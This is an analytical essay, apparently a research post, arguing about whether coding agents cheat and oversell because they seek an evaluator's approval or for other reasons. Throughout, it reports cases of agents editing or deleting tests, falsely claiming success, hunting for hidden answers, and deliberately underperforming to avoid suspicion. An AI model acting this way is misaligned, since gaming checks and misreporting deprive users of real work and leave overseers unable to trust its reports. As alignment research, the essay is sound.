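# Evaluator-approval seeking as an explanation of misbehavior in reasoning models

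## The misbehavior in question and three explanations of it

Evaluator-approval seeking is a proposed explanation of certain misbehavior in reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a method of learning from scored attempts, to write out a chain of thought before it answers or acts. Many people now use these models as coding agents, programs that read and edit a software project's files and run commands on their own. Coding agents solve hard problems, but they sometimes cheat on the tests that check their work or tell the user that a job is finished when it is not. Researchers already have three explanations: the models pursue reward, they pursue the appearance of success, or they repeat tricks that worked in training. The choice between explanations matters because each predicts different behavior in situations that training never covered.

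### How developers train and grade a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The only score at this stage is the prediction error, and nobody judges the model's answers. A pretrained model will therefore continue a false text as readily as a true one. It also picks up a great deal of information, some of it about machine learning, because the text includes papers and articles on how companies train language models.

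The next stage is preference training, which is reinforcement learning on judgments of which answer is better. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a rater would pick. It then scores new answers from the language model, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers replace part of the human judging with a language model that applies written principles. Either way, the score is based on a judgment that can be mistaken, so a wrong answer can score well. One known by-product is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

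Verifiable-reward training (often called RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) scores the model with a program instead of an opinion. The developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a fault in a software project along with unit tests, which are short programs that each check whether one piece of the software returns the right result. After the model has written its chain of thought and taken its actions, the program checks the answer or runs the tests and issues a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Much useful work, such as a research report, cannot be checked this way, but a language model with a written rubric can score it.

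The grader is the program, reward model, or language model with a rubric that scores the output in training or testing. An evaluator is anyone or anything that judges the output, including graders, raters, users and the developer.

The reward acts on the model through an update rule. In policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the rule in simplified form is

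$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, τ is one complete attempt at a task, R is the reward for that attempt, b is a baseline such as the average reward on similar attempts, and π_θ(τ) is the probability that the current model produces that attempt. The rule makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and attempts that score below it less likely. It depends on what the model did and how it scored, but has no term for why the model did it.

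### Cheating and overselling

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. The term doesn't specify a motive. One case, from June 2026, involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the evaluation organization METR tested before its release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by the safety-testing organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes METR's findings. The model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that exposed details of hidden tests. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

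In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models coding problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still went looking for it. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database where the version-control system stores old files, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and they differed in how often and how far they searched.

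Other benchmarks also show that the behavior is widespread, though its frequency varies widely. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three proprietary coding agents it examined, even on problems with unambiguous instructions, and far more where the instructions were ambiguous. *SpecBench* (2026) documented agents that memorized the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the software. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, as described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, puts the cheating probability at 78 percent for Grok and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from tasks that leave room for cheating, so they don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative, since they suggest that something in how each company trains its models matters.

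The other fault is overselling, which means describing work as better or more complete than it is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one published session, the agent was updating a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it. In its chain of thought, the agent noted the removal and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact." It then reported "Integration Tests Converted" to the user with a green check mark. Zhang found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent of the 8,600 sessions.

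The rate is much higher in a setting designed to catch the behavior. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of documents or code and compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some assigned files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it did not tell the user. Runs that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. The two figures do not conflict, because Zhang counted only severe cases in everyday traffic, while Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in a task with many files.

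Cheating and overselling often occur together, as in this example. A user asks a coding agent to repair a program so that its tests pass. One test expects a function to return 40, but it returns 38. The agent tries several repairs, and none works. It then opens the test file, changes 40 to 38, reruns the tests, which now all pass, and reports that it has fixed the problem.

The example is plausible. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "test-oracle tampering" among the shortcuts open to coding agents, meaning that the agent changes the tests, the expected outputs or whatever else determines whether its work is correct. Zhang's agent did much the same when it deleted the test. Højmark and colleagues also describe two models that the research organization Redwood Research trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests. The training rewarded accepted solutions regardless of how the model reached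 them, and both models learned to modify the test files. Because Redwood set out to produce reward hackers, this shows only that verifiable-reward training can teach models to tamper with tests, and is little evidence of how often commercial training does.

### Three readings of the edited test

The oldest explanation is reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because it believes they will raise the score used in training. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) described "reward-on-the-episode seekers," systems that value some part of the reward process for its own sake. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over which training pushes the model to do well, such as one coding task from start to finish. Carlsmith described these systems as a possibility and did not claim that existing models were of this type. He was mainly concerned with schemers, models that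 seek reward only as a means to gaining power later. Højmark and colleagues trace the concept of a reward-seeker to Carlsmith, to a 2025 post by Vivek Hebbar of Redwood Research, and to work by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that the idea deserves to be taken seriously because it is simple. Training reinforces a single goal across every task if the goal applies to all of them, but reinforces a trick that suits one kind of problem only on that kind. A schemer needs the extra step of reasoning that it should seek reward only because doing so serves its long-term plan. Training never exercises the part of that reasoning that determines when to stop, so it might fade. Mallen adds that reward on the episode is only one of several related goals a model might acquire, and that it is far from certain to acquire any of them.

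On the reward-seeking account, the agent in the example edits the test because it believes that passing tests raise its score, and it claims success in case the score also depends on its report. A session with an ordinary user normally has no training score, but Mallen argues that a reward-seeker may well act as though it were in training, because it might be.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a second explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He calls it apparent-success-seeking, in which the model chooses actions because they make the task look well done, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He came to this view after long use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often oversold their results on difficult tasks. He suspects that the main cause is poor grading of work that is hard to check, since work that only looks finished can score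 as well as finished work. He calls the idea speculative and says his unusual tasks probably made the faults more common and more visible.

An apparent-success-seeker edits the test because the repair looks complete when every test passes. It writes the confident report for the same reason. It need not have any view about whether a score depends on the result.

The remaining explanation, a learned exploit habit, involves neither kind of goal. The model repeats a reinforced routine in familiar situations without considering score, appearance or evaluator. This explanation draws on *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which Alex Turner (2022) disputes the common assumption that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each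 press makes the preceding kind of action more likely in similar situations. Because the robot's decisions up to that point were about trash, the presses strengthen its disposition to grab trash when trash is in view. The robot need not consider the button in any of those decisions.

Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers just because it selects for high reward, since it selects equally for everything that reliably goes with high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care mainly about it.

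Turner's argument applies less clearly to language models than its popularity suggests. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, and in the essay he says that he had not analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is serious because, on Turner's own account, a thought about reward that comes before a reward will be reinforced, and a pretrained language model has already learned about rewards and graders from its training text. His argument shows that training on reward need not produce reward-seeking, but it does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely in a reasoning model.

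Later writers apply this explanation to coding agents. Gui concludes that searching for leaked answers is "a learned shortcut," acquired in training environments that did leak them. In the companion post to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can consistently mark difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about reward. Mallen likewise distinguishes rote tricks, such as writing the expected answer to a faulty test directly into the program, from reward-seeking. He suspects that these tricks are less dangerous because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar situations. On this reading, the agent edits the test because of what often came before a high score in training. When a repair would not work, changing a test or its expected value often did, and so did a cheerful closing summary.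 The agent repeats both steps when it can't get a test to pass and can edit the file.

The example gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations. All three predict the edit and the false report, and none predicts anything else the user could see. Examining the training run would not settle the matter, because the update rule responds to actions and scores. A reward-seeker, an apparent-success-seeker and a model acting from habit that all edit the same test earn the same reward, and training makes all three more likely to do it again. More generally, Mallen points out that a model with one simple goal and a model with a collection of narrow motives can both behave in nearly the way that training favors most. A chain of thought that doesn't mention graders doesn't settle the matter either, since, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without putting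 them into words.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model that reasoned at length about how their answers would be scored and often followed a hint about reward even when it contradicted a direct instruction. The post concluded that "we can't tell what it is," because a model that wanted reward for its own sake would have looked the same as one that wanted it for some further purpose. Some readers, however, took the behavior as proof that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

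The categories also overlap in practice, and an agent might edit the test for several of these reasons at once. Greenblatt thinks most of the behavior he saw may come from a jumble of motives that training reinforced, with no single notion of apparent success behind them. This brings his account close to the habit account. Mallen extends some of his analysis of reward-seekers to models that pursue only "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task."

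Under a fourth explanation, evaluator-approval seeking, the agent edits the test and reports success because it has learned to do what it believes a particular evaluator will judge favorably. This behavior would be an extension of the sycophancy that preference training produces.

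## What evaluator-approval seeking means

Almost any trick that survives training has scored well with some evaluator. Evaluator-approval seeking, the fourth explanation, therefore has to claim more than that an evaluator would approve of an edited test. It claims that the agent edited the test because it expected a favorable judgment, and would have done something else if it had expected an unfavorable one.

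### A definition by counterfactual

A model seeks the approval of evaluator E to the extent that its choice changes with its belief about what E would judge favorably, while three other things stay the same: what the model believes will raise its training score, how finished the work looks, and which actions have worked in similar situations before. Keeping these constant rules out three rival explanations, so any change in the choice must come from the model's belief about E's judgment.

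Suppose the agent that changes 40 to 38 in a test file finds a project note in which the users say they read every change to the tests and regard such edits as cheating. Suppose it also knows that their opinion doesn't affect any score. The edited test would still pass, the result would look just as complete, and the situation would still resemble those in which the edit earned a reward. If the agent leaves the test alone but would have edited it without the note, it was seeking the users' approval. If it edits the test anyway, their approval either didn't matter to it or mattered less than something else.

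A simple equation makes the definition more exact. Let p be the probability that the model chooses an action, such as the edit, over its alternative:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_E\,b_E + \beta_S\,s + \beta_L\,l + \beta_H\,h$$

Here b_E is 1 if the model believes E would prefer the action and 0 if it believes E would prefer the alternative. In the same way, s records whether the model expects the action to score higher, l whether the action makes the work look more finished, and h whether it has worked before. The coefficient β_E is the strength of approval-seeking toward E. If it is 2 and the model would otherwise be evenly split, the belief that E favors the edit raises the probability of the edit from 50 percent to about 88 percent. Motives may not combine additively in real choices, but the equation allows several to operate at once, which fits the mixed behavior Greenblatt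 describes better than an explanation based on a single motive.

The definition concerns the model's belief, so E need not hold the view the model attributes to it, and the model need not write the belief down. Højmark and colleagues also define their measure of reward-seeking counterfactually, as the causal sensitivity of behavior to beliefs about what the grader prefers. They also found it hard to change one belief without changing others. They built a model organism (a model deliberately trained to have a known disposition) that tried to please OpenAI's leadership. They then used invented documents to teach it that EU law favored a certain way of writing Python. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it adopted the style.

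"Would judge favorably" refers to the verdict E would reach based on what E is likely to see. If the model instead aimed for what E would approve of with full knowledge of the work, it would have no reason to hide a deleted test and would come close to serving E's real interests. Approval seeking can explain cheating and overselling only because evaluators don't see all of the work.

Approval-seeking also overlaps only partly with sycophancy. Sycophancy is a behavior, and a model may flatter people out of habit. If it keeps flattering a user who it knows detests flattery, it isn't seeking that user's approval. Approval-seeking can also produce behavior that isn't sycophantic, such as blunt criticism when the evaluator values it.

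### Whose approval, for what purpose, and for how long

A claim that a model seeks approval is incomplete unless it specifies the evaluator, because possible evaluators see different parts of the model's work and their verdicts affect the training score in different ways.

| Evaluator | What it typically sees | How its verdict reaches the training score |
|---|---|---|
| User | The final message and perhaps the changed files | Only if the developer trains on user feedback |
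| Human rater | Two answers to the same prompt | Through the reward model that learns from the rater's choices |
| Reward model | The answer | Directly |
| Language model with a rubric | The output, perhaps with a log of actions | Directly |
| Test program | What the code returns | Directly |
| Developer | Test results, sampled transcripts, complaints | Indirectly, through decisions about what to train for and what to release |

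A reward model is meant to predict a human rater's judgments, so the two are easy to confuse. But its predictions contain systematic errors, and another model can learn them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) releases a copy of a model that exploits such errors and hides that it does so. The model gives responses that the reward model scores highly even where a human rater would see no improvement. The researchers deliberately trained it to do this, so it shows that a model can pursue reward-model scores instead of a rater's approval, but it is not evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

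In an appendix to the essay on fitness-seekers, Redwood Research's Mallen describes an AI that wants above all for things to look good to the developer, so that the developer never notices anything worth fixing. He credits the idea to Sam Marks, calls the motivation highly natural, and expects it to be hard to notice. Such a model would hide a deleted test from the developer even if the test had no effect on its score.

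Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which treat reward or approval as an end, from instrumental ones, which use it to protect some other aim, such as escaping modification or gaining influence later. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both, because both adapt to the grader in the same way while supervised. The counterfactual definition of approval-seeking excludes a model that wants approval only because approval raises its score. Such a model stops following E once the score is fixed, so its β_E is zero and it is a reward-seeker. The definition still includes models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it in order to stay in use or avoid retraining. If supervision ended, an instrumental seeker would lose its reason to please anyone, while a terminal seeker would still want approval but might have nobody to get it from. Højmark and colleagues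 expect a model's behavior to diverge from the developer's intentions at that point.

The span of the motive can vary too. Mallen distinguishes AIs that care about the reward on a whole episode from AIs that care only about the return on their current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Language models usually receive one reward at the end, so the two aims produce the same behavior in training. Others, he suggests, might care about influence over a whole deployment. Approval has similar spans. An agent might want a good reaction to its next message, a good verdict on the finished task, or a lasting good opinion over months of work. The agent that edits a test and reports a repair is plainly not protecting its long-term reputation with the user, who is likely to discover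 the fault sooner or later. So if approval explains the edited test, it is probably approval over a short span, or approval from an evaluator who will never check.

Mallen adds that an episode is a set of actions that share a reward, and need not match a transcript. If a developer trains a model to confess its cheating and rewards the confession separately, the confession is its own episode. A short-sighted approval-seeker could cheat to satisfy one judge and then confess to satisfy another, with the same motive both times.

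### Telling approval apart from its neighbors

Approval and reward differ when an act earns a high score from a grader but displeases the evaluator in question. Højmark and colleagues show a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model doing this. The user asked for an odd number, a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4, so it was not seeking the user's approval. An evaluator can also like an act that nobody scores. Suppose the tests have run, the score is final, and the user asks for a short account of the work. An agent that shapes this account to the user's tastes gets approval but no reward. A reward-seeker has no motive to do this unless it suspects that the session is part of training.

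A real case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues recount, is harder to classify. A model got unauthorized access to the correct answers to its task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." It gave up accuracy because of what a reader might think, as an approval-seeker would. But a reward-seeker would do the same if it expected to lose the reward if discovered, and a schemer would do it to avoid being caught and retrained.

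Seeking an evaluator's approval differs from seeking apparent success, because work can look finished and still displease the evaluator. For example, some users tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a test fails for a reason it doesn't understand. These users would rather receive a half-done repair with a question than passing tests with a cheerful summary. An apparent-success-seeker is still drawn to the cheerful summary, while an approval-seeker that has understood the instruction will ask. Approval seeking also differs from habit, since a routine that worked for past evaluators may displease the present one, who may want something that no training episode ever reinforced.

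Developers hope that a model will follow their intent, which in ordinary cases produces the same output as seeking their approval. The outputs differ when the developer judges badly. Suppose a company wants honest reports of failure, but its staff skim transcripts and tend to prefer confident ones. A model that follows the company's intent reports the failure, while one that seeks the staff's approval writes the confident report and also withholds a correct warning that it expects them to find tiresome.

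Some models may fall in between because they are mistaken about intent. Mallen imagines an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training to think that the user wants whatever earns reward. It would act much like a reward-seeker, yet might improve if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. A LessWrong comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* reports something similar in practice. In some alignment tests, models performed "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to interpret the misaligned act as what the developers had wanted. This reasoning could come from a sincere wish to follow intent or be an excuse for an act the model had already settled on, and the chain of thought would look alike in both cases.

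The last related concept is metagaming, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) define in a post for OpenAI as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario." They found that it increased over some of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 and newer models their capabilities, and that the increase extended to alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is a kind of reasoning, so it can occur without approval-seeking, which is a way of choosing what to do. For example, a model may remark that a task looks like a test of honesty and then act as it would have anyway. A model may also seek approval without metagaming, by adapting to a user's known tastes without thinking about tests or training. Højmark and colleagues draw the same distinction between metagaming and reward-seeking.

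Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that metagaming does no harm on its own and may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* questions whether their published transcripts show metagaming. This dispute matters less for the approval explanation than it might seem, because even if every transcript were a clear case of metagaming, the rise would show that models think more about graders, but not whether they act to please them.

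### A judge without opinions, and judges who disagree

The definition concerns what the model believes, so it can apply even when the evaluator is a test program that returns pass or fail and has no opinions. Models do reason about programs as if they were judges. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, an o3 checkpoint writes "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and concludes that failing unit tests mean a fail.

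The program's verdict and the score are the same thing, so b_E and s always have the same value, and no observation could assign the behavior to one coefficient over the other. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* offers a partial solution with an analogy to school grades. Some students want good grades in a sense that doesn't depend on what the teacher writes down. If the recorded grade is too low, they still take pride in work that has everything the teacher was looking for. A model could want a test program's verdict in the same way. Mallen's reward-on-the-episode seeker, by contrast, would take the chance to overwrite the number that training uses, even if the tests were failing. But both are ways of wanting a score, so calling one of them approval adds little.

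The edited test shows the problem with extending the notion of approval to programs. The original test passes 40 and always fails 38, so an agent that alters it has replaced the judge without gaining its approval. The edit makes sense if the agent wants to look successful to someone who sees only the result, such as a user, a rater, or a developer reading summary statistics. So where programs do the grading, the approval explanation needs a further evaluator behind the program, and it has to explain why a model trained on test results would care about that evaluator. Reward models and language-model graders raise a weaker version of the problem. Their judgment is the score during training, but the model can also meet the same kind of judge in settings that don't produce a score.

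Users and graders may also disagree. Suppose the user forbids any change to the test files and the grader counts only passes. Saying only that the agent seeks approval predicts nothing here, because the prediction depends on whether the coefficient for the user or the one for the grader is larger. If both are large, the agent can satisfy both, since each sees only part of the work. It edits the test for the grader and tells the user that it repaired the function. On this reading, cheating and overselling are a single policy toward two audiences, which would explain why they so often occur together. This reading is speculative, and a competing explanation is that the agent is a reward-seeker whose score depends on both the tests and the report.

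### Earlier versions of the idea

The earliest version of this idea in the AI safety literature is Ajeya Cotra's "sycophant." She compared training a model to an owner hiring someone to run their business. Three kinds of hire perform well while the owner is watching. Saints want what the owner wants. Schemers play along until they can use the business for their own ends. Sycophants want the owner's short-term approval, and they will get it by means they know the owner would reject.

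Cotra's sycophant combines several motives that the explanations of the edited test treat separately. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* retells her account, describing sycophants as people who want to make you happy, satisfy the letter of your instructions, and make the business look successful to you. Making you happy is approval-seeking, and making the business look successful is apparent-success-seeking. The letter of the instructions is close to what a grader with a fixed rubric would score. Cotra didn't need to separate these motives because she was contrasting all such models with schemers.

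On Carlsmith's more exact definition, a model games training if it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some component of that process. He calls a model that wants such a component for its own sake a terminal training-gamer, or a reward-on-the-episode seeker. A rater's approval can be such a component when it affects the score, so a model that wants that approval for its own sake falls into this category. But the category requires the model to know that it is in training, and approval-seeking doesn't, since a model that had never heard of reinforcement learning could still care what the person in the conversation thinks of it.

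In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes proposes a related mechanism, an "Approval Reward" built into the human brain. In his example, when we and a woman named Zoe pay attention to each other, we feel good if she feels good and bad if she feels bad. The signal then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent and we only imagine what she would think. Byrnes thinks this is why people seek credit, avoid blame, and take pride in following rules that nobody is there to enforce.

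He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it follows the rules. The robot would learn something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules," which has a deceptive side. Both the person and the robot care about approval in an everyday sense, but only the person can be relied on when nobody is looking. Coding agents that cheat resemble the robot. An agent with the human kind of approval-seeking would imagine the user finding the altered test and be put off by the thought.

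Byrnes also thinks that language models show some approval-seeking because they learned it by imitating people, and that an agent built by reinforcement learning alone would have none unless its programmers wrote it into the reward function. If he is right, some approval-seeking is present before preference training begins, and preference training could only strengthen or redirect it. He leaves open whether the behavior would persist as language models grow more capable.

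### Approval on a causal graph of motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris compare possible motivations by placing them on a causal graph that runs from the AI's actions to the influence a motivation will have on the AI's behavior in deployment. Mallen uses the graph to identify three families of motives that would do about as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want this influence on deployment behavior, or something shortly before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after it, such as long-term power. The third family consists of collections of narrow motives from much earlier in the chain, where rote tricks also belong.

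With the evaluator's part spelled out, the main path looks roughly like this:

$$\text{action} \to \text{how the work looks} \to \text{grader's verdict} \to \text{reward} \to \text{reinforcement} \to \text{influence in deployment}$$

Looking good to a grader can lead to the grader's approval, which in turn leads to reward. Grader approval is close enough to reward that Mallen counts seeking it as fitness-seeking, since he includes AIs that want the score a reward model would assign. User approval affects reward only if the developer trains on user feedback. Developer approval matters without going through reward, because the developer decides which model to release and what to train away.

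The placement affects how plausible each version is. A motive on the main path keeps earning reward in new tasks, whereas a motive on a side branch loses reward whenever it conflicts with the score. On a coding task with a fixed set of tests, an agent that refuses to edit the tests because the user would mind scores lower than one that edits them without being caught. Heavy training of this kind should therefore weaken approval-seeking toward users, or turn it toward graders, if such conflicts are common enough in training. If they are very rare, there is no reason to expect training to weaken the motive.

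Mallen also observes that motives further along the chain tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice. By that rule, seeking a grader's approval would be a comparatively mild fault. Seeking the developer's approval is a worrying exception, because the model's goal is for the developer to see nothing wrong.

### The objection that this is only reward-seeking

A skeptic can argue that there is no separate fourth explanation, based on the definition that Højmark and colleagues use.

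1. During training, a high score is a favorable verdict from the grader.
2. A model that represents its grader and adapts to what it believes the grader favors is therefore a reward-seeker.
3. An approval-seeker represents an evaluator and adapts to what it believes that evaluator favors.
4. The evaluators whose approval could explain cheating and overselling are all graders, or monitors that do a grader's work.
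5. So evaluator-approval seeking is reward-seeking under another name.

The first premise is true of reward models, rubric graders and test programs, but not quite true of human raters, because the score comes from a network that predicts their choices and sometimes gets them wrong.

The second premise is a choice of definition. Højmark and colleagues say they use "reward-seeking" more broadly than earlier writers, who mostly reserved it for seeking the signal used in training. They extend it to seeking approval from test graders and from monitors that watch a model in use, because they want one term for several failures that a single measurement can detect. That is sensible for their purpose, but it cannot show that a model seeking a high training score and a model seeking a monitor's approval have the same motive.

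The third premise follows from the definition of approval-seeking, so the argument depends on the fourth, which is doubtful. The users who read the false reports are usually neither graders nor monitors. Højmark and colleagues treat the user and the developer as alternatives to the grader, so by their classification a model that follows the user against the grader is not seeking reward. They also trained three model organisms to be broadly sycophantic, one toward the user, one toward the grader and one toward OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their measurement identified the right target for all three, but on the other three sets of tasks the user organism leaned slightly toward the grader. These results are still good evidence that such dispositions can exist separately and that an experiment can distinguish them. They are weaker evidence about models in use, because a small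 amount of targeted training produced the organisms.

Distinguishing the explanations also matters in practice. Under Redwood Research's spillway proposal, developers would train a model to seek a high score, then tell it in ordinary use that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. A model that seeks only the score would then gain nothing by cheating, but one that seeks approval could still gain from it, because a guaranteed score doesn't guarantee that the user will think well of the work.

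The objection still holds for one version of the claim, in which the evaluator is the grader and its verdict sets the whole score. Approval and reward then never differ during training, so the update rule can't favor one motive over the other. Which motive grows would depend on what the model was already inclined to care about when training on scores began. For a commercial reasoning model, that inclination comes from pretraining on human text and any preference training the developer has already done.

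## Whether sycophancy training could produce it

The proposed route from sycophancy to cheating, in which training on test results strengthens an existing inclination to please people, depends on four premises.

1. Preference training rewards answers that please the person judging them.
2. The model learns from this to pursue approval, and not merely to repeat a set of agreeable habits.
3. The disposition persists when the model works as an agent, for example when it repairs software.
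4. The disposition extends from people to automated graders.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Researchers have suspected since at least 2023 that preference training contributes to sycophancy. In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across commercial assistants. They also found that human raters, and the reward models that learn from them, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win a comparison even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

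In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it flattered users too much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that post-training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. The episode is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of preference training because a developer can change several things in one update.

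Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' tastes change a model's behavior. In their idealized version of preference training, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the model before preference training, r is the reward, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the base model endorses it 30 percent of the time, and every endorsement scores one point higher than every correction. With β = 1, the endorsement rate rises to about 54 percent. If the base model had endorsed the belief only 1 percent of the time, the same reward would raise the rate to less than 3 percent. On this analysis, preference training amplifies a tendency that the model already has, and has little effect where the model is confident of the right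 answer.

The reward gap comes from the raters. The reward model can learn to favor endorsing or correcting a user's belief only from comparisons between an answer that endorses it and one that corrects it. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones, so a few pairs in which almost everyone picks the correction can outweigh many pairs in which raters slightly favor endorsement. Raters might favor endorsement because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, training on users' own reactions would be riskier than training on independent raters' judgments.

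Researchers tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on most. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common on the prompts where the reward models favored it and less common on the others.

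Preference training can amplify sycophancy without being its origin. Between pretraining and preference training, most developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One benchmark measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, another how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and a third how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training.

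The table shows how many percentage points each later stage added to the sycophancy score, calculated from the scores that Yang and colleagues report.

| Model and stage | Drops a correct answer | Sides with stated opinion | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, preference training | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3, preference training | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |
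| OLMo 3, verifiable-reward training | +4.1 | +11.7 | −1.1 |
| Tülu 3, verifiable-reward training | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.3 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase in the table came from OLMo 3's verifiable-reward stage, contrary to what the usual account predicts. Tülu 3's score barely changed at the same stage, so the increase may be specific to how OLMo 3's developers ran that stage.

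Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. In each model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, they identified a direction that tracks agreement with the user, and they scored training examples by how strongly they activated it. Supervised and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples. In every model family, the four most sycophantic datasets were supervised. Within the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference stage also selects for agreement to some degree.

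These results weaken the usual account less than they seem to. Much of the supervised data came from frontier models that had already had preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from that training. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and their preference training used pairs of better and worse answers directly. A commercial developer that trains for longer, using reinforcement learning against a reward model, could see a larger effect.

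Earlier researchers disagreed about whether base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, are sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that they disagreed partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviors with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Either the prompt contained a claim, such as "I think the answer is B," or the user objected after the model answered.

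Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims in much the same order as the models later trained from it. But the base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," abandoning 20 percent or fewer in almost every group of questions. All the later checkpoints abandoned correct answers more often than their base model did, and the released versions did so on more than half of the questions where they had been least certain. This behavior appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

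Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure the model's lead, which is the gap in log probability between its own answer and the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Later training made the leads about two to twenty times larger, so a trained model may change its answer less often than its base model even when the push is just as large.

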